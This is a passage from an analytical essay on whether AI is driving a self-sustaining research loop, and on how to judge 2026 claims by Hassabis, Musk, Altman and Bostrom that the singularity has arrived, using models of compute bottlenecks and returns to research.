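AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline model, labour replaces computing power easily, so AI could speed up research without more chips. Their second model accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. In that model, labour can hardly replace computing power, so a thousand times as many AI researchers with the same chips would make almost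 no extra progress. The data are not enough to determine which model is right, and that question matters more than any plausible correction to r.

Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability. Raising A further, from 100 to 1,000, adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

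A third limit comes from tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that gives more AI labour per chip from software that can take over more kinds of work. More AI labour per chip does not remove this bottleneck by itself, so the human share of research tasks also has to shrink. Aghion and colleagues found the same bottleneck for the whole economy. If each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human share by 0.5%, technology has to become four times as good to halve that share. The model omits compute bottlenecks, so even a favourable result would not show that the loop can run on existing chips.

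The loop could be strong for a while and then weaken. Code that already uses half a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches strips them quickly, so the harvest accelerates dramatically at first whether or not the robot later gets taller. If it doesn't, the harvest then returns to its old pace.

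Evidence from the companies so far covers parts of the loop. In a comparison of research decisions that Cunningham and colleagues cite from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap on an open-ended safety problem, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the experiment did not test two of the steps that could delay a real research programme.

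Other figures measure what goes into research. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. This spending shows that researchers value the agents, but the strength of the loop depends on how much the agents speed up the next model's improvement. The 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's own capability index, reported in November, would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining loop only if Anthropic's chips and staff had not also been growing faster.

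### Four speakers and one word

These estimates can be used to assess the public statements of 2026. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". In a podcast released three days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026).

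Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that, as far as he knows, none of them has defined the term. Their statements contain no measure or threshold, so any account of what they mean is partly guesswork. The table also includes Nick Bostrom, who replied to Altman by comparing the singularity to a black hole's event horizon.

| Speaker | Likely meaning | What would show it false |
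|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A change of era that is near but still ahead | Many years in which AI hardly improves |
| Musk | Machines that surpass people at many things | Almost nothing, since machines already do |
| Altman | A gradual change of era in which AI improves AI | Progress that stops accelerating once chips and staff stop growing |
| Bostrom | A point of no return that people may cross unawares | People stopping or reversing the process after the supposed crossing |

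All four are closest to the phase-change reading. None of them claims that anything will become infinite, and only Bostrom's comparison is about what people can know.

A week after his first post, Musk gave as his reason that AI "is already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). That standard would date the singularity to the pocket calculator, which was already superhuman at arithmetic. Axios defines the singularity as the point when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is almost as easy a standard to meet. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have made tools with tools since the age of flint. Any positive feedback satisfies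 the Axios definition, whereas the threshold models require feedback strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

Altman's earlier writing was more careful. "The Gentle Singularity" claimed that humanity was already past the event horizon (discussed in Fortune, 2025), but it described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said this was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. Fortune (2026) contrasts Altman's gradual transformation, during which people stay in control, with Ray Kurzweil's unmistakable break. This overstates Kurzweil's position, since his curves are smooth too. But Fortune rightly points out that, in Altman's version, each new ability can count as another sign that the change has arrived. The claim needs some possible result that would refute it, and Altman has not offered one.

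In comments to Business Insider reported by Shivam, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that neither he nor, in his view, Altman believes AI has met the threshold. He cited Altman's statement only a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a strong reply if the singularity means that AI has taken over AI research, but it is weaker as a test of self-sustaining acceleration, because the share of work that AI does is different from the strength of the feedback loop. With r at 0.8, AI could do all the research and progress on fixed chips would still slow down.

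Marcus tries several definitions of the singularity and finds that none has been met. He writes that people have not merged with AI and can still see ahead and switch the systems off. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, he uses ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, current AI can do at most two. That is good evidence that AI does not yet surpass people at everything, but weak evidence about the research loop, because a system could become excellent at designing AI while still writing poor screenplays. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one.

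A reply from the University of Sydney uses Vinge's 1993 paper as its standard and draws two conditions from it, that the machine improves itself repeatedly and that it exceeds human intelligence. Vinge's 1998 restatement required only superhuman minds and progress that is harder to understand. The two conditions are still useful because an AI could meet either one without the other. An AI that exceeds human intelligence but cannot improve itself would be very important, but it would not start an intelligence explosion.

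Bostrom does not claim that humanity has crossed the line. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he said that someone who falls into a black hole glides over the horizon while everything "still seems the same as before". He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning. He compared them to a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. The black hole comparison concerns irreversibility, which ordinary measurements of AI progress do not cover. Marcus's remark that people could still shut AI down is the relevant objection, but they may not be willing to do so. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, was among the more than 1,100 people who signed a statement in July asking governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If that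 is right, the point of no return depends on politics as much as on software, and a working agreement between companies or governments could move it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth expects people to recognize the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that every point on an exponential curve looks critical to someone standing there, so feeling that the present is critical is not evidence that it is. That is sound, but there could still be a critical point, because a curve with r above 1 does have a special date. To find out whether they are on such a curve, the companies would have to hold chips and staff constant for a while and see whether each improvement still arrives faster than the last.
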